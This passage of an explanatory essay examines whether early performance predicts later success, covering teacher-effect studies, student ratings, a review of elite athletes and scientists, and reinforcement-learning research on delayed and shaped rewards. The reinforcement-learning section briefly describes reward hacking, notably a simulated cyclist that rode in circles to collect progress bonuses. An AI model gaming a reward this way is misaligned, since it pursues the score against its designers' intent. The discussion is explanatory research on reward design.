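The evidence for harm is weak. The covariance between the early and later effects is not statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.0051 to 0.0043. Given the variances that Carrell and West report, the central estimate implies a correlation of about −0.15, but the interval includes every possible correlation from −1 to +1.

When the professors are ranked by their estimated effects on calculus and on later courses, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.68. Part of this correlation probably comes from the method of estimation, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. Some classes do well in both calculus and later courses for reasons unrelated to the professor, such as an unusually able group of students. The statistical model accounts for this with a class effect, which is almost identical in the early and later courses.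 When a professor's students do well in both, the model attributes much of their success to the classes. When they do better in one than in the other, it attributes more of the difference to the professor, which raises one of the professor's two estimates and lowers the other.

The estimated effects would therefore tend to be negatively correlated even if the true effects were unrelated. A rough calculation with the reported variances, for professors who each taught seven classes of 20 students, gives an artificial correlation of −0.3 to −0.4. If the true correlation is −0.15, the estimates should have a correlation of about −0.5 to −0.6, close to the −0.68 that Carrell and West found. They also plotted each professor's early result in one class against the later result in another, which avoids this problem. They describe that relationship as negative too, but don't report its size.

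The same caution applies to the findings about experience. Professors with more than three years of teaching had early effects 0.79 standard deviations lower than those of less experienced colleagues, and later effects 0.66 higher. Because both figures use the same estimates, they would partly mirror each other in any case. They are good evidence that experienced professors' students did better in later courses than their calculus scores would suggest, but weaker evidence that experience lowers calculus scores.

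A professor's early effect is a poor guide to their later one. Professors differed about as much in their later effects as in their early ones, by around 5 per cent of a standard deviation in student scores. With a correlation of −0.15 between the two, the early effect would account for about 2 per cent of the variation in the later effect.

Carrell and West suggest several explanations for a negative link between a professor's effect on calculus scores and their effect on students' results in later courses. Professors had a copy of the exam in advance, so the less experienced ones may have taught mainly what was on it, while others taught more broadly. Students who had been coached for one exam may have expected the same in later courses and studied too little. Or students who got a poor calculus grade may have worked harder afterwards to make up for it, in which case their improvement would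 not reflect better teaching. The data can't separate these explanations.

### A similar result in Milan

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, followed 1,206 students who started at Bocconi University in 1998. The university randomly assigned them to a class for each compulsory course, and teachers of the same course used the same syllabus and exam.

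Here the negative relationship is statistically clear. In classes where the early effect was one standard deviation higher, the effect on grades in other compulsory courses was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation lower. Chance assignment of abler students to some classes can't explain this, because it would have raised both effects.

However, Bocconi's teachers marked the papers of their own classes, so a teacher's large positive effect on early grades may partly reflect generous marking. Generous marking alone would only weaken the link between early and later grades. The link would turn negative only if generous marking also harmed students, perhaps by leading them to work less. Another problem is that the measure of later success includes grades in other courses from the same term. A teacher who persuades students to spend more time on one subject could raise their grades in it and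 lower them elsewhere, without teaching anything that misleads them later.

### A positive result in Phoenix

*Measuring Instructor Effectiveness in Higher Education* (De Vlieger, Jacob and Stange, 2019), the largest of the three studies, had the opposite result. It covered 2,243 instructors who taught algebra to about 340,000 students at the University of Phoenix, a large for-profit university, and compared grades in a first algebra course with grades in the second. Instructors' effects on grades in the two courses had a correlation of 0.60, so instructors who raised grades in the first course usually raised them in the second too.

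Part of this correlation arose because many students had the same instructor for both courses, and an instructor who marked generously could raise both grades. In face-to-face teaching, 81 per cent of students had the same instructor twice, compared with fewer than 1 per cent online, where the university assigned students to sections almost at random. The online correlation was only 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.10.

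De Vlieger and colleagues also looked at face-to-face sections in which no student had the same instructor again. The correlation fell to 0.14 for grades but was still 0.55 for final exam scores, which leave less room for generous marking. This is the best evidence in the three studies that some teachers are better both early and late.

| Study | How students got their teacher | Correlation of early and later effects |
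|---|---|---|
| Carrell and West | At random | −0.15 (−0.68 for ranks of estimates) |
| Braga and colleagues | At random | About −0.25 |
| De Vlieger and colleagues, online | Almost at random | 0.17 |
| De Vlieger and colleagues, face to face | Mainly by campus and start date | 0.66 |

### Why the studies disagree

Advance knowledge of the exam can't explain the disagreement by itself. The University of Phoenix also gave its instructors the standard tests, so they had the same opportunity as the academy's professors to teach to the test.

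The gap between the early and later measures may matter more. Phoenix students typically began the second algebra course about a week after the first, and each course lasted five weeks. The second course continued the same subject, so almost anything that helped in the first would still be useful. The academy's later results came from courses in mathematics, physics and engineering. A method that looks good over ten weeks of algebra might look worse after two years of engineering, but the Phoenix study didn't follow students into comparable courses.

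Another likely reason is that teachers differed more in general skill at Phoenix than at the academy. The academy's professors taught small classes to a fixed syllabus, and a professor one standard deviation above the average raised scores by only 0.05 standard deviations. In face-to-face classes at Phoenix, the figure was about 0.3. Instructors there could add their own materials and exams, and many worked part-time at campuses that did their own hiring. When some teachers are much better than others at everything, their students do better both early and late. This can hide a trade-off between preparing students for the exam and teaching them what they will need later, as large differences in ability did in the earlier example of employees with ten spare hours a week.

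Standardised teaching has a different effect online. Phoenix's online instructors mostly used the materials they were given, and their effects on the second course were only about 0.04 standard deviations. With so little variation in later effects, even a large study can't measure the correlation precisely.

In the studies with random or nearly random assignment, estimates of the relationship between a teacher's early and later results range from about −0.25 to 0.17. They suggest that early results predict later ones poorly, and it is unclear whether the usual relationship is slightly negative or slightly positive. None of these estimates supports preferring teachers whose students do badly at first.

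### Student ratings as feedback

Universities often judge teaching by student ratings, which arrive before anyone knows how students will do in later courses. At the academy, ratings correlated at 0.36 with professors' effects on performance in their own courses and at −0.31 with their effects on performance in later courses. The calculus professor with the worst effect on later performance ranked sixth in the ratings. Students gave higher scores to professors with larger positive effects in their own courses, even when asked how much they had learned.

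Braga and colleagues found the same pattern. They report that teachers whose effect on students' later performance was one standard deviation higher got overall ratings about half a standard deviation lower. This probably overstates the link, since the later effect accounted for only about 2 per cent of the differences in ratings left after allowing for other factors, compared with about 8 per cent for the early effect.

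Their explanation is that students rate a course by how pleasant and rewarding they found it, so they give lower ratings to demanding teachers, who make them work. In support of this, ratings were lower on rainy days, even though students were judging the whole course and filled in the forms before the lecture. The negative link was also much weaker in classes with many high-ability students, who may find hard work less of a burden.

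At Phoenix, ratings had a correlation of 0.44 with teachers' early effect on grades and 0.24 with their later effect. For effects on final exam scores, the correlations were 0.08 and −0.08. Ratings there did little to identify teachers who helped later learning, though they didn't favour those who harmed it.

A teacher who repeats whatever earns good ratings is learning by trial and error from prompt feedback on the wrong outcome. Braga and colleagues suggest asking students for their opinions later, after they have had a chance to use what they learned, though by then they may have forgotten much of the course. A university could also send teachers the later grades of their former students, which would remove the bias but not the noise. At the Air Force Academy, a professor would need results from between 10 and 25 classes before the random error in their average was as small as the typical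 difference between professors, but the professors in the study had taught about seven classes each.

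## Career records of top performers

Studies of teaching follow students for a few years at most, but career records in sport and science cover decades, so they show both who led early and who finished at the top. In a 2025 review in *Science*, Güllich and colleagues combined 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who had reached the international top in sport, science, chess or classical music. They concluded that the very best had typically progressed more slowly and practised more widely in their early years than those who finished just behind them.

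Epstein's *Range* (2019) presented an earlier version of this idea to many readers. The book opens with Tiger Woods, who took up golf as a toddler, and Roger Federer, who played many sports before he settled on tennis. Epstein argues that Woods's route suits orderly fields such as golf and chess, but that most people work in fields where breadth helps. Güllich and colleagues report slow starts among the best chess players and broad practice among the best athletes in every type of Olympic sport. These findings would link slow starts to success even in fields that Epstein counts as kind.

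### Two groups with few people in common

Most of the evidence comes from sport, which has objective results, clear levels and many people trying to improve. Some studies start with successful juniors in their teens and count how many reached the same championship level as seniors. Others start with successful seniors and look up their junior results. Together they cover more than 50,000 athletes. Of the juniors who competed internationally, 82 per cent never did so as seniors, and 72 per cent of the seniors who competed internationally had not done so as juniors.

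Güllich and colleagues combine these percentages to conclude that international juniors and international seniors are nearly 90 per cent different people. If 18 of 100 international juniors also become international seniors, and those 18 make up 28 per cent of the senior group, there are about 64 international seniors. The two groups then contain 146 different people, of whom only 18, or 12 per cent, belong to both.

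The review gives a similar figure for chess, but most of it arises because many more players pass through the junior list than the senior one. The world top ten for players under 14 had 77 different members between 2001 and 2006, because players soon grow too old for it. The senior top ten had only 26 between 2015 and 2024. That is about thirteen new juniors a year, compared with about two new seniors. Even if every newcomer to the senior list had once been on the junior one, only about one junior in seven could have reached the senior list, and the two groups would still be about 86 per cent different people.

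As with the 10,000 entrants described earlier, two groups can be strongly linked even when a high percentage of their members are different people. The review reports that graduates of elite American universities and people in the top 5 per cent of earners are 85 per cent different people. If each group makes up 5 per cent of the population, elite graduates become top earners at five times the overall rate.

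The link is much stronger in sport. In seven samples with 1.8 million athletes, Güllich and colleagues found that the odds of reaching senior international championships were 49 times higher for athletes who had reached the junior ones. If 18 per cent of those juniors reach the senior championships, about 0.4 per cent of the other athletes do. If junior and senior performance are jointly normally distributed, these figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.67 between them. The correlation is probably lower among the good teenagers a national coach chooses from, because their results vary much less than those of the whole field, which includes children who play for fun.

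### Behind at 14, ahead at the peak

Güllich and colleagues compared championship results from age 14 to 22 for 508 athletes who became world-class and 420 who reached only national class. The future world-class athletes did worse at first and overtook the others later. Earlier meta-analyses of athletes had similar findings, including *What Makes a Champion?* (Güllich, Macnamara and Hambrick, 2021).

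During the early part of the 28 years before the prize or nomination, the work of 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry ranked lower in citations than that of 1,595 nominees who never won. This comparison is a less direct test than following people from a fixed age, because a prize and a nomination may come at different points in a career.

The chess comparison has only 24 players. Those who had ranked in the world's top three were on average 48 rating points stronger at their peak than those who had ranked fourth to tenth, but 62 points weaker at age 14. A player with a 62-point advantage is expected to score about 59 per cent against the weaker player. With so few players, the gap could easily be due to chance. The players also turned 14 in different decades, when opportunities to play rated games differed.

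Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that many world-class adults were already ahead of most of their peers when young, so "behind" is relative in these comparisons. The review names the former world chess champion Viswanathan Anand as someone who seemed less remarkable in his early years. A reader commenting at The Common Reader, a literary newsletter, objects that Anand played for India's senior team at 15, won the national championship at 16 and became a grandmaster at 18.

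They also acknowledge, citing research with more than 1.1 million participants, that better early performance predicts better later performance among young people and among adults below the top level. They claim that this relationship reverses only among adults at the highest levels.

### Specialists, generalists and three explanations

Practice histories show a similar contrast. The best junior athletes had started their main sport earlier than weaker juniors, practised it more and practised other sports less. World-class seniors had started their main sport later than national-class seniors, practised it less and practised other sports more. On average, they had trained in two other sports for nine years during childhood and adolescence.

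The evidence outside sport is more varied. Compared with winners of Germany's highest national science award, German Nobel laureates had worked in more fields and had taken longer to become full professors. Among 911 operas by 59 famous composers, the more successful ones tended to come from composers who had written fewer operas in the same genre but more works across all genres. Scientists, artists and film directors tended to produce a run of major works after several years of trying different subjects or styles.

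These differences are moderate. In athletics, the world-class and national-class groups differ in breadth of practice by about 0.51 standard deviations. If we picked one athlete at random from each group, the world-class one would have had more practice in other sports about 64 per cent of the time. The differences in science and music are similar in size.

Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

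- **Search and match.** People who try several disciplines are more likely to find one that suits their talents and tastes.
- **Enhanced learning capital.** Varied practice teaches people how to learn, which pays off over many years in their main discipline.
- **Limited risks.** People who don't specialise early are less likely to suffer burnout or overuse injuries, or to get stuck in something they no longer enjoy.

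In all three explanations, the slow start is a side effect of time spent elsewhere, as with the employees who divided ten spare hours between preparing for a review and learning. But the explanations lead to different predictions. If breadth helps people find the right sport, practising other sports should help much less once they have chosen, whereas if it improves learning, it should still help. The opera results fit the learning explanation better, because these composers had already found their profession. If breadth mainly prevents injury and burnout, it should increase the number of people who keep going, but studies of successful adults don't include those who stopped.

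### Selection as a rival explanation

Critics quickly argued that the reversal came from the choice of sample. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the review had conditioned on a collider, and the behaviour geneticist Michel Nivard ran simulations to show how this could produce the reversal. In them, early and adult performance are positively related in the whole population but negatively related among elite performers. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes Nivard's conclusion that the negative slope is "the mechanical consequence of selection".

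The computer scientist Alex Dimakis made the same point and added one about base rates, in an argument the statistician Andrew Gelman quotes in Statmodeling's *2015-vintage replication-crisis-era junk science floats into the news*. Dimakis notes that although most top adults come from the far larger group outside the junior elite, an elite junior is about 40 times as likely as other people to reach the adult elite. This is consistent with the review's odds ratio of 49. Dimakis complains that Güllich and colleagues discuss this advantage deep in the paper and give it too little weight in their conclusions.

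Güllich and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. In their review, they reject two statistical artefacts as explanations, the narrow range of ability among top performers and the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones, because neither would explain a negative relationship. That is a fair answer to both objections, but it doesn't address collider bias.

Nivard's criticism would clearly apply to a correlation calculated from a list of people who were stars either as juniors or as adults. But the review compares world-class and national-class athletes, grouped by their adult level, and leaving people outside a group out of the study doesn't change that group's average junior result. If the athletes in the data are representative of each adult level, the world-class adults really were behind the national-class adults, on average, when they were young.

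A comment at The Common Reader suggests starting with elite adults and asking whether early performance predicts differences among them. Güllich and colleagues did roughly that for athletes and chess players. The Nobel comparison is more vulnerable to bias, because a scientist can earn a nomination through a long record of influential work or through one great discovery. Nominees without a strong early record then need an unusually important later one, which could make slow starters look more likely to win.

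Selection can also make a slow start look like an advantage in athletes' results. Suppose a 16-year-old with a junior medal keeps her squad place through two poor seasons, while a teammate without a medal has to leave unless she improves quickly. Ten years later, the slow starters who are still competing will be unusually talented or determined, because the others have left. They may well outperform the former medallists even if a slow start only held them back. Another comment at The Common Reader raises the possibility that late bloomers reach the top only if they have more talent than people who started earlier.

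The 2026 preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* tests the selection argument in simulations and on longitudinal data from chess and athletics. It reports that selection alone can weaken or reverse helpful early predictors among top adults, and that the result depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly the researcher defines the elite. This is good evidence that a reversal among champions needn't mean that they developed differently. It doesn't prove that selection produced every reversal in the review, and a negative relationship caused by selection would still describe the selected group correctly.

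Gelman first criticised the review harshly but later came to a similar view. In a postscript, Gelman accepts an anonymous commenter's point that the descriptive results are what they are, and says it was unfair to attack the researchers for presenting them. Gelman remains sceptical of their suggestion that the shared pattern reveals widespread, possibly universal, principles of how people reach the top.

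### What a selector should do with the reversal

Even a genuine negative relationship among elite adults doesn't mean that a talent programme should avoid early stars. The following invented numbers describe a million children who take up a sport:

| | World-class adult | National-class adult | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early star | 30 | 400 | 9,570 | 10,000 |
| Not an early star | 70 | 600 | 989,330 | 990,000 |

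Early stars make up 30 per cent of world-class adults and 40 per cent of national-class adults, so world-class adults are less likely than national-class adults to have been stars when young. However, about one early star in 333 becomes world-class, compared with about one in 14,000 other children. Early stars are therefore about 42 times as likely to become world-class, and a programme that chooses among children should prefer them.

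The negative relationship would help someone predict which people who have reached at least national class will become world-class. In this group, about 7 per cent of the former early stars become world-class, compared with about 10 per cent of the others. A sponsor choosing among 22-year-olds who have all reached national class could reasonably favour those who developed late.

Güllich and colleagues call early top performance "not a sensible selection criterion" for programmes that aim to produce world-class adults, because most future champions come from outside the early elite. They recommend looking for children who practise several disciplines and whose early results are above average but not at the top.

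The review's own figures show how hard this advice is to follow. For every 100 international juniors there are about 64 international seniors, of whom 18 were in the junior group and 46 were not. A selector who passes over the 100 juniors needs to find another group in which more than 18 per cent will succeed. Even if all 46 had been just below international level as juniors, the group at that level would have to contain fewer than about 256 athletes. If it contained 1,000, fewer than 5 per cent would succeed. Breadth of practice might help to narrow the group down, but the difference of half a standard deviation comes from comparing successful adults with each other, so it doesn't show how well breadth predicts which teenagers will become champions.

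A milder version of the advice does hold up. Since 72 per cent of international seniors had not reached that level as juniors, a programme that admits only junior stars and takes no one later will miss most athletes who reach international level as seniors. It can keep choosing the best juniors and also admit people who improve at 18 or 20. Güllich and colleagues also recommend judging programmes by how their participants do as adults. This makes sense whether or not early stars are the best choice, because a coach whose funding depends on this year's junior medals has little reason to care about later results.

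The evidence that breadth causes success is weaker. Children who are good at everything may be invited to join several teams, and wealthier families can pay for more activities. Breadth, slow progress and less practice in the main discipline also tend to occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them matters, if any. A coach who deliberately slowed a child's progress would be copying one part of this pattern without knowing whether it helps.

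### Following everyone who starts

A better study would begin with everyone who takes up a sport and record what they do before anyone knows who will succeed. Researchers could enrol all the ten-year-olds who join a country's swimming clubs in a given period, then record their times, their hours of practice in swimming and in other sports, their injuries, and when and why they stop. They would also need birth dates and measures of physical maturity, because the older and more developed children in an age group often win early through advantages that won't last.

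With these data, researchers could estimate the chance of becoming world-class at each level of early performance. If the chance rises all the way to the fastest children, early results are a sound basis for selection. If it peaks below the top and then falls, Güllich and colleagues are right that the very best juniors are less likely to become world-class than those just behind them. Researchers could also use records of why people stop to tell whether slow starters do better in general or whether only the exceptional ones stay long enough to be counted.

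The follow-up would have to last into the athletes' thirties. *Hierarchical Bayesian Joint Modeling of Athlete Performance Trajectories and Latent Peak Ages* (2026) finds that sprinters and jumpers peak earlier than middle- and long-distance runners, while throwers and road runners tend to peak later. The review's curves for athletes stop at age 22, so in some events the order could still change after that.

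A study that follows children to adulthood would also have to be very large. If one child in 10,000 becomes world-class, it would need a million children to end up with 100 world-class adults. Competition records on this scale exist (the seven samples behind the figure of 49 cover 1.8 million athletes), but detailed practice records for so many people would be expensive. Researchers could save money by having all the children keep simple training logs, then analysing only the logs of those who succeed and of a random sample of the rest. Weighting the sample, as described earlier, would then give results for the whole field.

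Even this study wouldn't prove that breadth causes success, because families would still choose how their children practise. Researchers would need to assign practice at random. Güllich and colleagues suggest that a football coach might encourage players to spend two sessions a week on another sport, and a group of academies could test this by drawing lots to decide which players do so. If 2 per cent of academy players normally become professionals, then with 5,000 players in each group, 100 professionals from the usual programme and 130 from the broader one would be just enough of a difference to stand out from chance. Drawing lots for whole clubs instead of individuals would require more players. A trial of this size could show whether breadth helps academy players turn professional, but it would include too few future world-class players to test the claim about the very best.

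## Experiments with reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards by trial and error, can start with no experience, whereas students and athletes bring years of earlier experience that researchers can't remove. Researchers can also take away one part of the agent's feedback and repeat the training, so they can test more directly whether a failure comes from late, inverted or missing feedback.

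### How rewards change behaviour

At each step, the agent observes a state, such as its position in a maze, and takes an action. It then receives a numerical reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later ones reduced by the discount factor γ.

The most direct method is to run a whole episode and then make the actions in it more likely if the return was high. In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) analysed a simple version in which an agent makes twelve yes-or-no decisions and gets a reward only if all twelve are right. An agent that guesses succeeds about once in 4,096 episodes, so it makes almost no progress for a long time before improving. Adding a penalty for failure could trap the agent in an inferior policy, much as harsh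 scores led people in laboratory experiments to drop good strategies. Patel and colleagues also found that stricter conditions for a reward made learning slower but more accurate, both in theory and in two video games. A designer who compared strict and lenient rewards early in training could therefore wrongly choose the lenient ones.

The other main method is the one that the better labyrinth learner used, except that the agent here estimates the future reward from each state instead of each action. The temporal-difference update corrects this estimate, *V*, after every step:

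new *V*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

Here *s* is the state the agent has just left, *s*′ is the one it has reached, and *r* is the reward for the step. The expression in brackets is the prediction error, or how much better things turned out than the old estimate implied. The agent adjusts its estimate by a fraction α of this error.

Suppose an agent moves through four states in order and gets a reward of 1 when it exits from the fourth. The discount factor γ is 1, so the correct value of every state is 1. All estimates start at 0, and the learning rate α is 0.5.

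| Episodes completed | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Once state 4 has a value of 0.5, state 3 can rise to 0.25 in the next episode, so the reward's effect moves back only one state per episode.

With 20 states and an α of 0.1, the first state's estimate stays at exactly 0 for 19 episodes. After 100 episodes it is about 0.002, and it passes 0.5 only after nearly 200. A larger α would make the estimate rise faster, but it would also make the estimates fluctuate more when rewards vary by chance.

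If the first state also has a side door with an immediate reward of 0.1, the agent will estimate a higher value for the door than for the chain until it has made about 150 trips along the chain, although the chain's reward is ten times as large. An agent that always acts on its estimates will take the door and never make those trips. It has to keep trying actions that look worse, which also protects it from the hot stove effect.

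Monte Carlo learning avoids the slow backward movement by waiting until the episode ends and then adjusting the estimate for every visited state towards the actual return. In the 20-state chain, it would raise the first state's estimate to 0.1 after one episode. But the return includes everything that happened along the way, so an early action also gets credit or blame for later luck. Long delays therefore make Monte Carlo estimates noisy, while temporal-difference estimates stay wrong for a long time.

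### When the score leads to a dead end

Designers often reward an agent for progress as well as success, for example by scoring a robot on its distance from the goal. The score can be deceptive, meaning that following it leads away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares this to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart. To escape, they must first push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse.

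Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network controlled each robot, using six sensors that detected nearby walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. The networks improved by evolution rather than temporal-difference learning. An algorithm called NEAT repeatedly chose the highest-scoring networks, copied them with random changes and gradually made them more complex.

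In the standard version, a robot scored higher the closer it finished to the goal. In the other version, called novelty search, a robot scored higher the farther it finished from other robots. Its score was the average distance from its finishing point to the nearest finishing points among current robots and an archive of unusual earlier ones. The algorithm ignored the goal, except to stop when a robot reached it. As a check, Lehman and Stanley also ran a version with random scores.

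The medium maze had dead ends close to the goal. In the hard maze, robots had to pass through areas with much lower scores to reach the goal.

| Maze | Distance to goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, the distance score still helped. It led to a solution in every run, but took about 56,000 robot trials on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty search. In the hard maze, it was no better than random scores. A robot in a dead end near the goal scored well, but its descendants had to score worse before they could score better, and the algorithm usually eliminated those that scored worse.

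Novelty search also did better at teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its best walkers covered an average of 4.0 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres when the algorithm rewarded distance. A robot that starts to swing its legs rhythmically usually falls over at first, so rewarding distance can eliminate the movement that walking requires. More than 40 per cent of the distance-rewarded runs ended with a robot that took fewer than four steps.

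### Where novelty search fails

After Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search solved it only 5 times in 100. A robot could then finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. The distance score did no better, with 2 successes in 100, so going back to it would not have solved the problem.

Novelty search also depends on what counts as new. When Lehman and Stanley treated two robots as alike if they finished at the same distance from the goal, even in different parts of the maze, it solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A robot on the right path might then not count as new because others had finished at the same distance in a dead end. But the method worked well when they divided the maze into coarse squares and treated robots in the same square as alike, because robots in distant places still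 counted as different.

These results show that novelty search still needs some human knowledge. A person who decides to compare robots by where they finish already knows that location matters in a maze. For a business strategy or a medical treatment, it is much less obvious which differences matter.

Novelty search also does not favor better versions of a solution it has already found. Lehman and Stanley suggest refining its best results using an ordinary performance score, or rewarding both novelty and progress.

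### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer who uses a progress score has to make sure an agent can't earn more by collecting bonuses than by finishing the task. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm gave a simulated cyclist a bonus for progress towards its destination. The cyclist learned to ride in circles and collect the bonus on every lap.

A loop of two states can cause this. An agent starts at A, moves to B, and can then either return to A or go on to the goal, which gives a reward of 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, going straight to the goal is worth 9.9. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each move from A to B, because it brings the agent closer to the goal. The direct route is now worth 10.9, but moving back and forth forever earns the bonus on every second step and is worth about 50. With a γ of 0.9, the agent would still go to the goal, because the loop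 would be worth only 5.3 and the direct route 10. Weighting future rewards more heavily, which helped in the earlier examples, makes this problem worse.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids the trap. The designer gives every state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. Each move from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra reward of

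γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

This is potential-based shaping. If B has a potential of 1, and A and the goal have potentials of 0, moving from A to B earns 0.99 and moving back loses 1. The loss comes one step later, so its discounted value is also 0.99, and the loop earns nothing. The direct route earns 0.99 for the first step and 10 − 1 for the second, for a discounted total of 9.9, the same as without a bonus.

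The method works because the extra rewards cancel along any path. Over two steps from *s*₀ through *s*₁ to *s*₂, they add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] = γ²Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₀).

The middle state's potential cancels out, and the same happens on longer paths. If every final state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains, which the agent's actions don't affect. The bonuses therefore don't change the ranking of policies, even if the designer's guesses are poor. Ng and his co-authors also proved that other bonuses based on moves between states can't be guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

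Potentials must be 0 wherever an episode can end, a rule that is easy to overlook. Otherwise the total bonus depends on where and when the episode ends, and the agent may learn to seek a particular ending for its bonus. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which uses a vision language model to help set the potentials, stresses this rule.

Even correct reward shaping can give an agent misleading early rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that every step round a loop can earn a positive bonus. If A and B both have a potential of −10 and the goal has 0, each move between A and B earns 0.1. Looping forever earns a discounted total of 10, the same as going straight to the goal. The loop has no long-run advantage, but an agent that has just started learning sees only the positive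 bonus at each step.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a more dramatic example, a grid where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, as a fraction of the greatest possible distance. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns a bonus of at most about 0.12, while stepping into lava earns 0.5 because it ends the episode, which raises the potential from −0.5 to 0. Over a whole episode, the total bonus is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so only the main reward separates the two outcomes. The best policy is still to avoid the lava, but the agent has to learn this while the largest immediate bonuses are for stepping into it.

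Many designers don't use the potential-based form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studied rewards written by language models and notes that these were not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. It warns that a bonus given at every step can encourage the agent to prolong the episode, as in the loop between A and B. Rewarding each milestone only once prevents the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly, but can still change which route it prefers.

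### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

Shaping adds new rewards but leaves the late reward in place, whereas reward redistribution divides the return among the steps that produced it. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict an episode's return from the steps so far. They gave each step a reward equal to the change it caused in this prediction. The rewards still add up to the original return, so the best policies stay the same.

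In one test task, the best opening moves receive the worst early feedback. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect the return. If it goes up and then right, it loses 50 points at the second step and gains 150 at the end, for a total of 100. Any other start earns 50 points at the second step and nothing more.

Suppose the agent starts by moving at random in four directions. Its average return is about 53. Once it has moved up, the average rises to 62.5, because it now has a one in four chance of making the right second move, which would bring the return to 100. Redistributing the reward with a perfect predictor would therefore give +37.5 for the right second move and −12.5 for a wrong one. The original task misleadingly gave −50 for the right move and +50 for a wrong one.

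On this task, RUDDER learned significantly faster than temporal-difference methods and several kinds of reward shaping. Shaping did badly even though Arjona-Medina and colleagues based its potentials on the redistributed rewards. Shaping kept the original rewards, so the agent still lost 50 points for the right move.

In another task, only the first action affected the average return, and chance events after it added a lot of noise. The table shows how many episodes each method needed on average, depending on the delay:

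| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

Q-learning is a temporal-difference method that estimates the values of actions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that temporal-difference learning can need exponentially more updates as the delay grows, and they suggest that RUDDER's advantage here also grows exponentially. In these figures, the advantage is large but grows more slowly than that. When the delay became 3.5 times as long, Q-learning needed 5.8 times as many episodes and Monte Carlo learning needed 4.6 times as many, while RUDDER needed hardly any more.

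Results on 52 Atari video games were more modest. Adding RUDDER to a standard method raised final scores in 29 games and lowered them in 23. The improvement was clearest in four games the researchers had chosen because their rewards were delayed. The researchers acknowledge that RUDDER's extra network takes time to train, handles very long sequences badly and can create false rewards when its predictions are wrong. The network also has to see some episodes with a late reward before it can learn what led to that reward.

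Later researchers tried simpler ways of dividing the return. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one method that gives every step an equal share and another that fits the return using a random sample of steps.

### A spinning cylinder in a water channel

Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Using reinforcement learning to probe the role of feedback in skill acquisition*, tested a reinforcement-learning agent on a physical machine, where it controlled the rotation of a cylinder about 4 centimetres wide in a small channel of flowing water. One task was to increase the drag, the force of the water on the cylinder, and the other was to reduce it. The agent's reward at each moment was how much the drag had changed in the desired direction since the start of the episode.

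The agent always received the drag measurement, its own last command and the motor's actual speed. In half of the runs it also received a map of the flow behind the cylinder, which a camera and laser produced by tracking tiny particles in the water. Each run had 60 one-minute episodes, and each combination of task and information had ten runs.

| Task | Flow map in training | Final change in drag | Runs that came close to the benchmark |
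|---|---|---|---|
| Increase drag | Yes | +25.5% | 10 of 10 |
| Increase drag | No | +1.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Reduce drag | Yes | −32.4% | 10 of 10 |
| Reduce drag | No | −31.4% | 10 of 10 |

The benchmark was a simple back-and-forth rotation that Terpin and D'Andrea had found by trying many speeds. It increased drag by 26.6 per cent at one frequency and reduced it by 29.7 per cent at another. A run counted as close to the benchmark if it achieved at least 80 per cent of the corresponding change in at least one episode.

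The agent needed the flow map to learn how to increase drag, but hardly needed it once it had learned. When the researchers replayed the agent's recorded commands without any feedback, the results were almost as good. Other common learning algorithms also failed to increase drag without the map, including one that trained for ten hours.

The first version of the paper said that learning conditions could be "kind or wicked depending solely on the goal". The revised abstract drops this wording, and the revised text more carefully attributes the difference to the combination of the flow, the available observations and the reward.

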